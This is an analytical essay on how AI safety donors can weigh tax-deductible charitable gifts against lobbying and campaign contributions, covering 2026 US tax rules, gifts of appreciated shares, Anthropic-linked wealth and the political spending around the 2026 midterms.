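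Two even larger pools are less likely to help. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into its Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a limited liability company, so the rules for private foundations don't apply, and Anthropic decides how to use the money. So far the fund has committed $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, and Anthropic has talked about gifts to charities and direct payments to particular groups. Nothing in those plans suggests spending on lobbying or elections.

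The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has committed $25 billion but has not said when it will spend the money. It can't fund election work, and because its wealth depends on OpenAI's success, it is unlikely to fund lobbying for rules that OpenAI might dislike. Some groups would have to refuse its money to stay independent, including METR, a research charity that tests AI models from OpenAI and other companies.

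Some of the new donors also have other priorities. KSL reports that charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for gifts from the same people. Many donors will also rely on philanthropic advisers who may be as cautious as the large funders. The director of one animal charity talked with a couple of Anthropic employees but thought that relationships with advisers might matter more.

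Still, the new wealth could suddenly end part of the shortage, because much of it is unpledged. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the initial offering price. Canelakes notes that the company's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary" and "revocable". Even if the founders keep them, they will have about $28 billion left. If employees gave politics 1% as much as TechCrunch thinks they have pledged to charity, the total would be $230 million, almost nine times what Public First's super PACs reported spending for and against candidates in 2026. A few wealthy people could give that much to super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups without anyone's permission.

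They couldn't do it for candidates, because of the $7,000 limit. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, employees of AI companies gave Bores more than $450,000 directly, which would take at least 65 people giving the maximum. Anthropic alone has about 80 times that many employees, although some are foreign nationals. So for hard money, a rising share price will matter less than how many employees are willing to be named in a campaign's public filings.

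Anthropic's PAC is unlikely to change this much. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that the PAC will support candidates from both parties, and that many large corporations use PACs to help politicians who agree with their business interests. An employee whose main concern is AI safety may prefer to choose the candidates personally.

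### Anthropic's gift to Public First Action

Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action is the largest known contribution made without a charitable deduction to a group on the safety side. Someone in the field estimated in 2025, with wide uncertainty, that all direct advocacy for AI safety cost roughly $20 million a year. Anthropic's first gift, in February 2026, equaled that estimate.

When Anthropic (2026) announced its second gift to Public First Action, it said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. Many people had expected the money to pay for election advertisements. The February announcement of the first gift said that the group would educate the public about AI and promote safeguards, and several news outlets took this to include supporting candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to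 influence elections* reports that in April the company said it had prohibited the group from using that gift to influence federal elections. The later statement is broader because it also covers state and local elections. The company may have tightened the terms or only described them more fully, and outsiders have only the company's summary of them.

Anthropic disclosed the restriction after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law on federal contractors. The Defense Department had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*. The law bans contractors from making election gifts, but they can still give to a 501(c)(4) group for other purposes. Anthropic has not publicly attributed the restriction to this law. A company might also want to avoid attacking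 politicians who will later regulate it.

Public First Action can still use the money for lobbying, polling, staff and advertisements about AI policy. Such advertisements can come very close to campaigning. In one, the group told voters that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." This may not count as election work under IRS rules, since the group didn't tell anyone how to vote. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic's money paid for that advertisement.

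The gift may also help with elections indirectly. If Public First Action was going to spend other donors' money on public education, Anthropic's gift frees that money for super PACs. The gift also makes it easier for the group to comply with tax law. Lawyers have typically assumed that a 501(c)(4) group must keep election work below half of its spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on other work and had no other expenses, the $24 million it had sent its super PACs by the end of September would be 37.5% of its total spending. Without Anthropic's gift, it would have needed more than $24 million from other donors for non-election work to stay below half.

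In April, Transformer suggested that the restriction might make Public First a "paper tiger" in the midterms. That was too pessimistic, because other donors supplied the election money. In June, Transformer described the network as "indirectly funded by Anthropic". This is fair if it means the company's gift freed other money, but a reader could wrongly conclude that Anthropic paid for the advertisements supporting Bores.

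Because Public First Action already has a large sum that it can spend only on education and policy, a new gift without conditions is more likely to go to elections. Someone who wants to pay only for lobbying should ask for a similar restriction or choose a group that doesn't do election work.

### Sorting a pot of money

A donor can sort each pot of money by asking these questions in order.

1. **Who legally owns it?** If a foundation or the sponsor of a donor-advised fund owns it, it cannot pay for election work. The donor can ask whether the owner makes restricted grants to 501(c)(4) groups. Otherwise, it makes sense to use this money for charitable gifts the donor would have made anyway and keep personal cash for politics.

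2. **Is the owner a foreign national or a federal contractor?** A foreign national can pay for lobbying and public education but not elections. A contractor can give to a 501(c)(4) group for work unrelated to elections, but not to federal candidates or political committees. Its employees can give their own money if they are citizens or permanent residents.

3. **Has the owner already promised it to someone, or agreed to wait before selling it?** An employee should read the terms of any stock pledge, including whether it is binding and what the company will match. Stock that the employee can't sell until May cannot help a group that needs money in January.

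4. **Does only a policy or preference keep it out of politics?** An institution can reconsider its policy, though it may have good reasons to keep it. An individual has to decide whether a political gift is worth losing the deduction and any match from an employer.

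## Working out what a gift without a deduction costs

Giving up the deduction costs some donors nothing. Others could give a charity several times as much as they could give a campaign, at the same after-tax cost to themselves. The cost of forgoing the deduction depends on the donor's income, home state and other gifts that year, and on whether they give cash or shares.

Donors can compare two gifts by holding their own cost fixed. Suppose a donor could give either $10,000 to a charity or $6,500 to a lobbying group at the same after-tax cost. For the two gifts to do equal good, each dollar to the lobbying group would have to do about 1.54 times as much good as each dollar to the charity (10,000/6,500). This ratio is the break-even multiplier.

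### The rules for 2026

A July 2025 tax law, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made the charitable deduction less generous to people who itemize. Under section 170 of the tax code, they can now deduct only the part of a year's giving that exceeds 0.5% of their "contribution base". For nearly everyone, this equals adjusted gross income, the term the IRS uses in *Publication 505*. Someone with an income of $400,000 can't deduct the first $2,000 they give each year.

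Congress also limited what a deduction is worth to the highest earners. Their top rate is 37%, but section 68 of the Internal Revenue Code cuts their itemized deductions by 2/37. A $37,000 deduction shrinks to $35,000, which at 37% saves $12,950, or 35% of the original amount. People therefore call the rule a 35% cap. It doesn't affect donors in lower brackets, so someone who pays 24% on their last dollar of income still saves 24 cents per deductible dollar.

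The 37% bracket starts at $640,600 of taxable income for a single person and $768,700 for a married couple. The IRS's short summary compares taxable income with these thresholds, but the statute first adds itemized deductions back, as the Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026) explains. A couple with $900,000 of income and $200,000 of itemized deductions has $700,000 of taxable income, so they would lose nothing under the summary's test. Under the statute, they lose 2/37 of the $131,300 by which $900,000 exceeds the threshold, or about $7,100 of deductions.

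### The formula for cash

For a donor who itemizes and is considering a charitable gift of X dollars, the political gift with the same personal cost is:

equal-cost gift = X − (X − floor) × deduction rate

The floor is 0.5% of adjusted gross income, and the deduction rate is the donor's top tax rate, up to 35%. If X is below the floor, the equal-cost gift is X. The break-even multiplier is X divided by the equal-cost gift.

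Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million plans to give $1 million to a charity. The floor is $25,000, which leaves $975,000 to deduct. At 35% this saves $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. The donor could instead give $658,750 to a lobbying group or a super PAC for the same cost. The multiplier is 1,000,000/658,750, or about 1.52. Under the 2025 rules the gift would have cost $630,000 and the multiplier would have been 1.59, so the new law slightly reduced the amount of charitable giving a donor forgoes for each dollar given to politics.

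The floor applies to a donor's total charitable giving for the year. If this donor had already given $25,000 to a university, the entire $1 million would be deductible, the cost would fall to $650,000 and the multiplier would rise to 1.54. For donors in lower brackets who have already cleared the floor, the multiplier is 1.28 at 22%, 1.32 at 24% and 1.47 at 32%.

A donor with an income of $3 million has a floor of $15,000. If the donor gives $15,000 and makes no other charitable gift that year, the gift saves no federal tax and the multiplier is 1. If the donor has already given $15,000 or more to other charities that year, the gift saves $5,250 and the multiplier is again 1.54. Someone with that income may well support a school, a church or a museum, so the calculation needs to include their gifts outside AI safety.

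Even a donor with no other charitable gifts can avoid much of the floor's effect by giving several years' money at once. Tax advisers call this "bunching", and Kiplinger's *3 Major Changes to the 2026 Charitable Deduction* predicts that more high earners will do it. Five annual gifts of $15,000 would save our donor no tax, but a single gift of $75,000 would exceed the floor by $60,000 and save $21,000, for a multiplier of 1.39. The donor could put the $75,000 in a donor-advised fund and still send a charity $15,000 a year.

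### State taxes

Many states also let donors deduct charitable gifts, which lowers the cost of giving to charity further. The combined saving can be less than the sum of the state and federal savings, because people who itemize can deduct state taxes on their federal return, and a donor who pays less state tax has less to deduct. The limit on this deduction is $40,400 for 2026, and it shrinks for people with incomes above $505,000.

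Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples is single, lives in San Francisco, earns $350,000 and pays $28,000 in state tax. The engineer gives $10,000 in cash to a charity. The floor is $1,750, so the federal saving is 35% of $8,250, or about $2,888. *Don't Sell Stock to Donate* (Kaufman 2025) uses a California tax rate of 9.3%. If the state lets the engineer deduct the whole gift at that rate, the engineer saves another $930 in state tax but then has less state tax to deduct federally, which raises the federal bill by about $326. The gift costs $6,508, and the multiplier is 1.54. Without state tax, it would be 1.41.

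A donor whose state taxes are well above the federal limit keeps the full state saving. If they have already cleared the floor, their combined rate is 44.3% and the multiplier is about 1.80. State rules vary, and some states give no deduction, so donors have to check their own state's rules before using these figures.

### Donors who do not itemize

Most Americans take the standard deduction, which for 2026 is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a married couple. Only 9% of tax returns for 2023 had itemized deductions, according to the Congressional Research Service. The share was still only 21% for incomes between $100,000 and $500,000, but 83% for incomes above $5 million.

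From 2026, people who take the standard deduction can also deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts to charity, or $2,000 for a couple, but this is worth little. Gifts of clothing, furniture and other goods don't qualify (UF/IFAS, *New Rules for Charitable Tax Deductions*, 2026), and neither do gifts to donor-advised funds (CPA Practice Advisor).

Suppose an unmarried policy researcher earns $90,000, has $4,000 of other deductible expenses and gives a charity $10,000 in cash. The researcher is still better off taking the standard deduction. At a 22% tax rate, the new $1,000 deduction saves $220, so the gift costs $9,780 and the multiplier is 1.02. If the researcher has already given $1,000 to charity that year, the multiplier is 1.

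With $12,000 of other deductible expenses, the same gift would make itemizing worthwhile. After a floor of $450, the researcher's deductions would total $21,550, which is $5,450 more than the standard deduction. The gift would save $1,199 in tax, for a multiplier of 1.14. Applying the 22% tax rate to the whole gift would greatly overstate the saving, because only the deductions above the standard deduction reduce the researcher's tax.

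In the forum discussion of lobbying groups that Eevee started, one reader assumed that a 501(c)(4) group would have to be more than 1.5 times as effective as a charity to be worth supporting. That threshold is about right for a top earner who gives cash. Eevee replied that the threshold applies only to people who itemize deductions, which excludes some people with six-figure incomes.

### Shares that have risen in value

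Employees of AI companies often hold much of their wealth in shares. They owe capital gains tax if they sell those shares at a profit, but can sometimes avoid it by giving the shares away.

Suppose an employee has $100,000 of publicly traded shares that cost nothing and has held them for more than a year. Selling them would incur a federal tax of 23.8%, made up of the top capital gains rate of 20% and a 3.8% tax on investment income, and leave the employee with $76,200. A charitable deduction is worth 35% of the amount deducted. These figures leave out the floor and state tax for now.

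If the employee gives the shares to a charity, nobody pays the capital gains tax. The employee can also deduct the full $100,000, including the untaxed gain. The deduction saves $35,000, so the employee gives up only $41,200. A 501(c)(4) group can also receive the shares without capital gains tax, but the employee gets no deduction and gives up the full $76,200. The multiplier is 76,200/41,200, or about 1.85.

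Gifts to campaigns and super PACs get neither benefit. If the employee sells the shares first, they pay $23,800 in tax and have $76,200 left to give. (No candidate could accept that much from one person, so it would have to go to a super PAC or be split among at least 11 candidates.) Giving the shares directly doesn't help, because section 84 of the tax code treats a gift of appreciated shares to a political organization as a sale at market value. The employee would still owe the $23,800 and would have to pay it from other money. The multiplier is about 2.43, because each dollar the employee gives up provides that many dollars to a charity but only $1 to a campaign.

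A 501(c)(4) group that works on elections may owe tax when it sells donated shares. For tax purposes, its profit is the sale price minus what the donor originally paid, and that profit counts as investment income. Under section 527(f) of the Internal Revenue Code, the group owes tax on the smaller of its investment income and its election spending for the year, including spending through another organization such as a super PAC.

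The lawyer Gregory Colvin worked through the same $100,000 example in 2004, when the tax rate for such groups was 35% and donors paid 15% on capital gains. A group that sold the shares and spent the money on elections in the same year kept $65,000. If the donor sold the shares first, the group received $85,000, so Colvin preferred that route. Today the group pays the corporate rate of 21% and keeps $79,000, slightly more than the $76,200 it would get from a donor who sold first. The group can avoid the tax by selling the shares in one year and doing its election work in the next, if it has no other investment income in the second year. Before sending shares, a donor should ask whether the group can do this.

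| Recipient of $100,000 in shares | Recipient can spend | Donor gives up | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | $100,000 | $41,200 | 1 |
| 501(c)(4) group that owes no tax on the sale | $100,000 | $76,200 | 1.85 |
| 501(c)(4) group that spends the money on elections that year | $79,000 | $76,200 | 2.34 |
| Campaigns or a super PAC, after a taxable sale | $76,200 | $76,200 | 2.43 |

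A donor with plenty of cash should generally use these figures too, because they can give their old shares to a charity and buy new ones with the cash. The portfolio stays the same, but the donor no longer owes tax on the old gain. For the same reason, someone who supports both charities and candidates should usually give shares to the charities and cash to the candidates.

State tax can make the gap much wider. If California taxed the gain at 9.3% and allowed a deduction at the same rate, and the employee's other state taxes were above the federal deduction limit, a sale would leave $66,900 and the gift to charity would cost $22,600. The multiplier would be about 3.0 for a 501(c)(4) group and 4.4 for a campaign. California's top earners pay more than 9.3%, so the federal figures are too low for many people who have become rich from AI shares.

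The multiplier is lower if the shares have a purchase cost for tax purposes, as many employees' shares do. Employers usually report stock grants as wages when they vest, and the taxed value becomes the purchase cost. If the $100,000 of shares had a cost of $60,000, the federal multipliers would be 1.63 for a 501(c)(4) group and 1.80 for a campaign. The multipliers are also lower, at about 1.54 and 2.02, for a donor who would otherwise keep the shares until death. That donor gives up more by donating them, because heirs generally owe no income tax on gains from before the death.

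### Limits on deducting shares

The figures apply only if the donor can use the whole deduction. For gifts of shares to public charities, the deduction usually can't exceed 30% of the donor's income in a year, compared with 60% for cash. The limit for shares given to most private foundations is 20%. Donors can carry the excess forward for five years. Someone with a steady income of $1 million who gave $2 million of shares to a public charity could deduct at most $300,000 a year for six years, or $1.8 million. The last $200,000 would save no income tax, so giving that part to a 501(c)(4) group instead would cost the donor no more.

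Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025) explains that the floor reduces the deduction for shares before the deduction for cash. Donors whose gifts exceed a percentage limit can carry forward the amount they lose to the floor, but other donors lose it permanently.

How long the donor has held the shares matters even more. Someone who gives a charity shares held for a year or less has to subtract the gain from the deduction. If the shares cost the donor nothing, no deduction remains, so giving them to a charity costs the same as giving them to a 501(c)(4) group. Giving to a campaign still costs more, because the donor would owe ordinary income tax on the sale. At a combined rate of 40.8%, the campaign multiplier is about 1.69. The costs therefore change substantially once an employee has held new shares for more than a year.

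### Gift tax

Section 2501 of the tax code exempts gifts to political organizations, including campaigns and super PACs, from the federal gift tax. Donors sometimes worry that a big political gift will trigger the tax because it applies to some large transfers between individuals. In *Rev. Rul. 82-216* (1982), the IRS also gave up its claims on political gifts made before Congress created the exemption.

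For 501(c)(4) groups, the law was unclear for decades. Colvin warned in 2004 that a gift of more than $11,000 might be taxable at up to 48%, and said this risk led some donors to prefer political committees. Congress exempted gifts to 501(c)(4) groups as well in 2015, so older guides that recommend splitting such gifts to stay under an annual limit are out of date.

### Donor-advised funds and employer matches

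The formula doesn't apply to money already in a donor-advised fund, because the donor has already taken the deduction and gets no second one when the fund makes a grant. With new money, an employee who makes a political gift of $100,000 of shares this year instead of putting them into a fund gives up $41,200, the same amount as if the alternative were a direct gift to a charity.

An employer's match can change the result more than the tax rules do. On the federal assumptions above, the multiplier for an employee who gave up Anthropic's three-to-one match would be about 7.4 for a 501(c)(4) group and 9.7 for a campaign. With a one-to-one match, the figures would be 3.7 and 4.9. These figures value a dollar from the company the same as a dollar from the employee, so they are too high if Anthropic would have given the matching money to equally good charities anyway. The ordinary figures apply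 to an employee who has used up the match.

### Giving What We Can's pledge

Members of Giving What We Can pledge to give at least 10% of their income to whichever organizations can most effectively use it to improve other people's lives. The pledge's wording doesn't require the recipient to be a charity or the gift to be deductible, so a member who sincerely believes that a lobbying group or a campaign meets the standard can reasonably count the gift toward the pledge.

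However, a member who uses the equal-cost formula can give less than they promised. Suppose an engineer who earns $350,000 has promised $35,000. Counting only federal tax, a charitable gift of that size would cost about $23,400 after the deduction. A $23,400 gift to a super PAC would cost the engineer the same amount, but it would be only about 6.7% of their income. To keep the promise with political gifts alone, the engineer would have to give the full $35,000 without any tax saving.

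### Common mistakes

People often confuse the deduction with the exemption from capital gains tax. A gift of long-held shares to a charity gets both, while a gift to a 501(c)(4) group gets only the exemption. Transformer's article on hard money originally said that posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, recommended giving to campaigns to avoid taxes. It linked to Kaufman's post, which had warned that donors owe capital gains tax when they give shares to campaigns. After Kaufman objected in the comments, Transformer changed the text to say, also wrongly, that gifts of shares to 501(c)(4) groups were deductible. Kaufman wrote again, and the final correction, dated May 29, 2026, describes the rule accurately.

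A commenter on *Don't Sell Stock to Donate* made the opposite mistake, claiming that donors owe capital gains tax on shares they give to a 501(c)(4) group. Another correctly warned about the tax on groups that do election work, but gave the rate as 35%, which has been out of date since 2018. Kaufman's own post seems to make a smaller error by adding the 3.8% investment tax for a San Francisco couple with $200,000 of other income and a $10,000 gain. That tax starts at $250,000 for a couple, so they would owe about $2,430 on the sale, not $2,810.

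Professional advisers can be careless too. Haynes Boone's *One Big Beautiful Bill Revamps Charitable Giving Tax Rules for 2026* says that a top earner who gives $100,000 will receive "a $35,000 deduction", but $35,000 is the tax saving. A reader who took the law firm literally and multiplied $35,000 by the tax rate would conclude that the gift saved about $12,000 in tax, and would badly underestimate the cost of giving to politics instead.

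If a donor saves 35% in tax on a charitable gift, a political gift must do 54% more good per dollar to match it, not 35% more. The donor pays only 65 cents for each dollar the charity receives, and 1/0.65 is 1.54.

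## Judging the claim that political money does more per dollar

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, were debating political gifts long before the AI industry had super PACs. In 2021, *There's a role for small EA donors in campaign finance* argued that the movement had more money than good places to spend it, so a small gift to most causes no longer added much, but that campaigns were an exception because billionaires faced the same limit on gifts to a candidate as everyone else.

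Carrick Flynn's 2022 run for Congress in Oregon, on a promise to prevent pandemics, was a serious test of the claim. ASB (2022) argued in *The best $5,800 I’ve ever donated (to pandemic prevention)* that the contribution limit, then $5,800, gave small donors a rare chance to make a large difference. (ASB led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on pandemics but wrote in a personal capacity.) Flynn's side spent more than $14 million, including many millions from a super PAC that FTX's founder had funded. Flynn got about 10,400 votes, or 19%, at over $1,300 per vote. The winner got about twice as many votes with a seventh as much spending.

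Kaufman, who wrote the post on donating stock, had given to Flynn. In *Coming around to political donations* (2026), he concludes that donors should check early whether voters like a candidate, and that a previous win in a local election is a good sign. He found no compelling candidate for several years, then gave to Bores, who had won a seat in the state legislature. He now thinks political donations should be his main form of giving.

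### Few others can pay for it

Eevee thinks individuals do more good, other things being equal, by filling funding gaps at 501(c)(4) groups than at charities, because foundations can pay for so little lobbying. Kaufman extends the argument to candidates, who can't take charitable money or accept more from a rich donor than from him.

The legal part of this argument is right, but a shortage of funders doesn't prove that the work is worth funding. If the best unfunded research project would do ten units of good per dollar and the best unfunded lobbying project would do two, the research is still the better gift.

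The argument is stronger when it rests on whether other funders would replace a donor's gift. Suppose a donor stops giving to a research charity and a foundation covers 60 cents of every lost dollar. Each dollar from the donor was then adding only 40 cents to the charity's budget, so a dollar of political money only has to do more good than those 40 cents plus whatever the foundation would otherwise have done with its 60. Donors can ask the charity how likely it is that a foundation would make up the loss. By late 2026 the argument was much weaker for super PACs, which had found donors willing to give tens of millions of dollars, than for candidates and the smaller lobbying groups.

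### Laws can make safety research binding

A technique that makes AI systems safer helps only if companies use it. One company may adopt it voluntarily while a competitor skips it because it is slow or expensive. A law could require both to use it, and could also slow development, giving researchers more time.

For a political gift to lead to an effective law, it has to make a bill more likely to pass, the bill's main requirement has to survive amendment, and someone has to enforce it. If a campaign raises the chance of passage by two percentage points, the requirement has a 50% chance of surviving, and enforcement has a 50% chance of working, the campaign adds half a percentage point to the chance of an effective law. That may still be worth a great deal, but it is only a quarter of the campaign's effect on the chance of passage.

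Most of the evidence so far comes from the states. California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and then SB 53, which became law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, though in what Neyman calls "a weakened form." SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and neither requires any particular safety technique.

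Legislators also can't require a test that nobody has invented. Research and lobbying therefore each make the other more useful. The argument supports paying for both, but it doesn't show where a donor's next dollar would do more good.

### Political windows close

A person who works on AI safety communications argued in 2026 that a dollar given that year could buy things that a dollar given in 2028 could not. They reasoned that politicians were settling their positions on AI, that new groups need years to earn trust, and that dangerous systems might arrive before later donors could act.

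Neyman made a more precise claim about Bores, estimating that a gift made after December 31, 2025 would lose nearly half its value. Campaigns publish their fundraising every quarter, and a strong total helps a candidate win endorsements. Gifts made by that date would count towards the next public total, while January gifts would not appear until April. A donor can check this kind of claim because it gives a date and explains why the date matters.

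Claims that an opportunity is rare are harder to check. Neyman described the Bores campaign as the kind of opportunity that comes along every couple of years. Two days later Wiener entered a race for Congress, and Neyman judged a donation to Wiener about 75% as good as one to Bores. Neyman acknowledged the odd coincidence and estimated about a 20% chance of another opportunity that good in the next few months.

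Wiener's case also shows how waiting can benefit a donor. He was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat before she had said whether she would retire. Neyman thought there was a 60% chance she would, and recommended giving at once. She did retire, but a donor who waited for her decision would have avoided, by Neyman's estimate, a 40% risk of backing a challenger to one of the most powerful Democrats in Congress.

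The 2026 elections are over, so appeals that relied on them are out of date. The claim that political money does more per dollar still holds for small lobbying groups that can't wait for the new Anthropic money.

### Contribution limits reward numbers

Alexander compares AI safety with the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), which supports candidates who favour Israel. He considers AIPAC far more effective than any other single-issue group, partly because its supporters are numerous enough, rich enough and committed enough to give a lot of hard money. He calculates that 1,000 AI safety supporters giving candidates $7,000 each would provide $7 million, about as much hard money as anyone can raise for any cause.

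His arithmetic is correct, but half of each $7,000 is for the general election. In a district where one party always wins, the primary decides the seat, and a candidate could spend only $3.5 million of the $7 million on it. AIPAC also doesn't rely on hard money alone. Alexander describes it putting $10 million into defeating a member of Congress who opposes Israel, which would be very hard to do with capped gifts. AI safety donors who gave only hard money would gain politicians' goodwill but couldn't threaten opponents in the same way.

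### What AI company employees have given

Anthropic's employees are the closest thing AI safety has to such a donor base. By the end of March 2026, Transformer had found 302 donations from them to federal campaigns, worth more than $880,000. OpenAI employees had made 162 donations worth more than $300,000. Anthropic's donors gave an average of over $12,500 each, so there were only about 70 of them. The three largest donors gave more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, about a third of the total. A donor who gives each candidate the legal maximum would still have to support 21 candidates to give $146,000.

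Later filings show the same pattern. The San Francisco news site Mission Local examined filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that 45 Anthropic employees had given Bores $254,000 and 34 had given Wiener about $200,000. In mid-October, Transformer's running tally, *Anthropic*, listed about $780,000 from employees to seven candidates, including $263,000 to Bores, $202,000 to Wiener and $192,000 to Manny Rutinel, another candidate for Congress. The tally covers only races that Transformer tracks, so the total can't be compared directly with the $880,000 in March.

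The tally also lists $360,000 for AnthroPAC and more than $4.1 million for super PACs, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Employees gave super PACs over five times as much as they gave the seven candidates. Most of their political money went to outside spending, although Transformer had called hard money AI safety's possible "secret weapon".

For comparison, Transformer counted $274,451 from employees of Google, a far larger company, to candidates in the races it tracks. Anthropic's employees also give to state politicians. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reported gifts to candidates and committees in Massachusetts while legislators were considering AI safety rules. Such sums may go further in state races, which usually cost much less than races for Congress.

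A reader of Transformer's article on hard money objected that $880,000 was tiny beside the $25 million that AI super PACs had put into races by then. Hard money would have to be roughly 20 times as efficient to match it, the reader wrote, and asked whether that had happened in any comparable race. (The ratio is actually about 28.)

This is a good objection to the idea that employees' gifts could outweigh the super PACs overall. It matters less to someone deciding where to send $7,000, who only needs the gift to do more good in a campaign than it would elsewhere. The $25 million also came from both sides. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the total had passed $50 million by late June, and that pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million of it.

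Hard money can match outside spending in a few chosen races. Exame's *Anthropic, do Claude, dobra aporte eleitoral para US$ 40 milhões* (2026) cites a CNBC count showing that the two largest AI networks had spent at least $44 million supporting 40 candidates by the end of June. That averages $1.1 million per candidate, and 157 people giving the maximum could match it. Anthropic has enough employees to do this for several candidates, but the 45 who gave to Bores gave far less than that in total.

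### The advisers and the fivefold estimate

In October 2025, Stein-Perlman replied to Eevee's request for recommendations that some politicians and PACs "seem 5x as impactful as the best c4s" (501(c)(4) groups). He didn't explain how he got the number, name the recipients or define impact. He asked people who wanted to give at least $20,000 to message him privately, and said that only permanent residents of the United States could take part. He was more open about 501(c)(4) groups, recommending the Secure AI Project and the AI Policy Network.

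The 2026 appeal for political giving repeated the fivefold estimate. Its author thought it could be true but had not verified it or spoken to Stein-Perlman, so the estimate still rests on one person's unexplained judgement. The estimate also predates Anthropic's gifts and most of the super PAC money.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't tell a donor whether to give up a tax deduction, because it compares two kinds of gift that aren't deductible. The donor also needs to know how the best 501(c)(4) groups compare with the charity they would otherwise support. Suppose the donor's break-even multiplier is 1.54. If candidates are five times as good as those groups, a gift to a candidate is the better choice as long as the groups do at least 31% as much good per dollar as the charity. If candidates are only as good as the groups, the groups have to do 54% more good per dollar than the charity.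 So the decision can depend on the fivefold estimate, which has no published support.

Neyman has published much more. His appeal, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), came with a model of what a gift would buy, which Dickens tested in *Epistemic spot check*. In December 2025 Neyman estimated that a gift to Bores was about 25 times as good as one to a standard AI safety charity such as the Long-Term Future Fund. He asked American citizens and permanent residents to consider the effect on their careers before giving. He ranked Wiener's campaign second.

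The figure of 25 depends partly on what the donor cares about. Neyman puts the chance that AI does not take over at 75%, and the chance that the future then goes extremely well at 20%. He also thinks that most of the value at stake lies in futures that go extremely well. The benefit of a gift is then roughly:

0.2 × (change in the chance of no takeover) + 0.75 × (change in the chance that things then go extremely well)

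On these numbers, adding a percentage point to the second probability is worth 3.75 times as much as adding one to the first. Neyman thinks Bores is unusually competent and honest, and that this would help the future go well even if AI never tries to take over. He guesses the multiplier is about 10 for donors who care only about preventing a takeover. Someone who doubts that donors can judge a politician's character should also use a lower figure.

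Much of the advisers' other work is private. Neyman organized a working group to find and rank political opportunities, and Kaufman gave to several candidates on the advice of some mix of that group, the Secure AI Project and other politically minded effective altruists. People who want more detailed recommendations can fill out a form, though in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) Neyman doesn't promise to answer. There are sensible reasons for privacy, since a published ranking could show opponents whom to attack, and frank remarks about a politician's weaknesses could end up in an advertisement. But privacy also keeps outsiders from checking the advisers' reasoning for mistakes.

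Estimates like these tend to be too high even when the adviser is careful. Someone who assesses 50 opportunities and recommends the one that looks best will often pick one they have overestimated. As a rough correction, a donor could assume that a typical political gift is about as good as the alternative, and that the adviser's errors are as large as the real differences between opportunities. The best guess is then the square root of the estimated multiplier, which is halfway between 1 and the estimate on a scale of multiples. An estimate of 5 becomes about 2.2, and 25 becomes 5. A corrected multiplier of 5 would still justify losing the deduction for most donors, but this correction may be too small for an adviser with no track record.

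### What research says about lobbying

Nobody seems to have measured the returns to lobbying for AI safety. The best-known estimate for any kind of lobbying comes from a study of a 2004 tax holiday that let American companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of about 5% instead of 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz, 2009) found that companies saved about $220 in tax for every $1 they spent on lobbying.

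That average is a poor guide for donors. The study covers a law that passed, so the many failed lobbying efforts don't lower it. Congress might also have passed the law with much less lobbying. And the companies wanted a tax cut for themselves, which is easier to get than a safety rule that a rich industry opposes.

Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) avoids part of this problem by covering proposals that failed as well as those that passed. Kang built a statistical model of lobbying for and against energy policies in the 2007–08 Congress and found that spending had only a very small effect on whether a policy became law. But the policies were worth so much to the companies that the average return was still over 130%. The argument for AI safety lobbying also multiplies a small change in probability by very high stakes. However, an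 energy company can estimate the value of a tax credit fairly well, while estimates of the harm an AI law would prevent can differ by factors of a hundred or more.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington and interviewed more than 300 people involved in them. The side with more money won only slightly more often, and usually nothing changed, whatever either side spent. This is mildly encouraging for a small group facing a rich industry, but the lack of change is a problem for anyone who needs Congress to pass something new.

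It also suggests that defending existing rules is easier than winning new ones. Public First Action opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws, according to Exame, and Congress's usual inertia helps it block them. That inertia hindered the Center for AI Policy, which wanted a national licensing system.

Small effects also make it hard to tell good lobbying from bad by looking at results. Suppose a group raises the chance that a bill passes from 10% to 12%, which could be a good result. A researcher would need about 3,800 similar bills with the group's help and 3,800 without it to detect that difference reliably, so a donor learns almost nothing about the group from whether one bill passes.

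Donors therefore look for indirect signs of quality. Dickens likes ControlAI partly because it writes a lot about what it does. Such writing makes a group easier to judge, but relying on it could favour groups that write well over groups that lobby well. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator earned 24% less after that senator left office. Clients apparently pay for personal connections. A donor can ask about these, but they lose value when the politician leaves office.

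### What research says about campaign money

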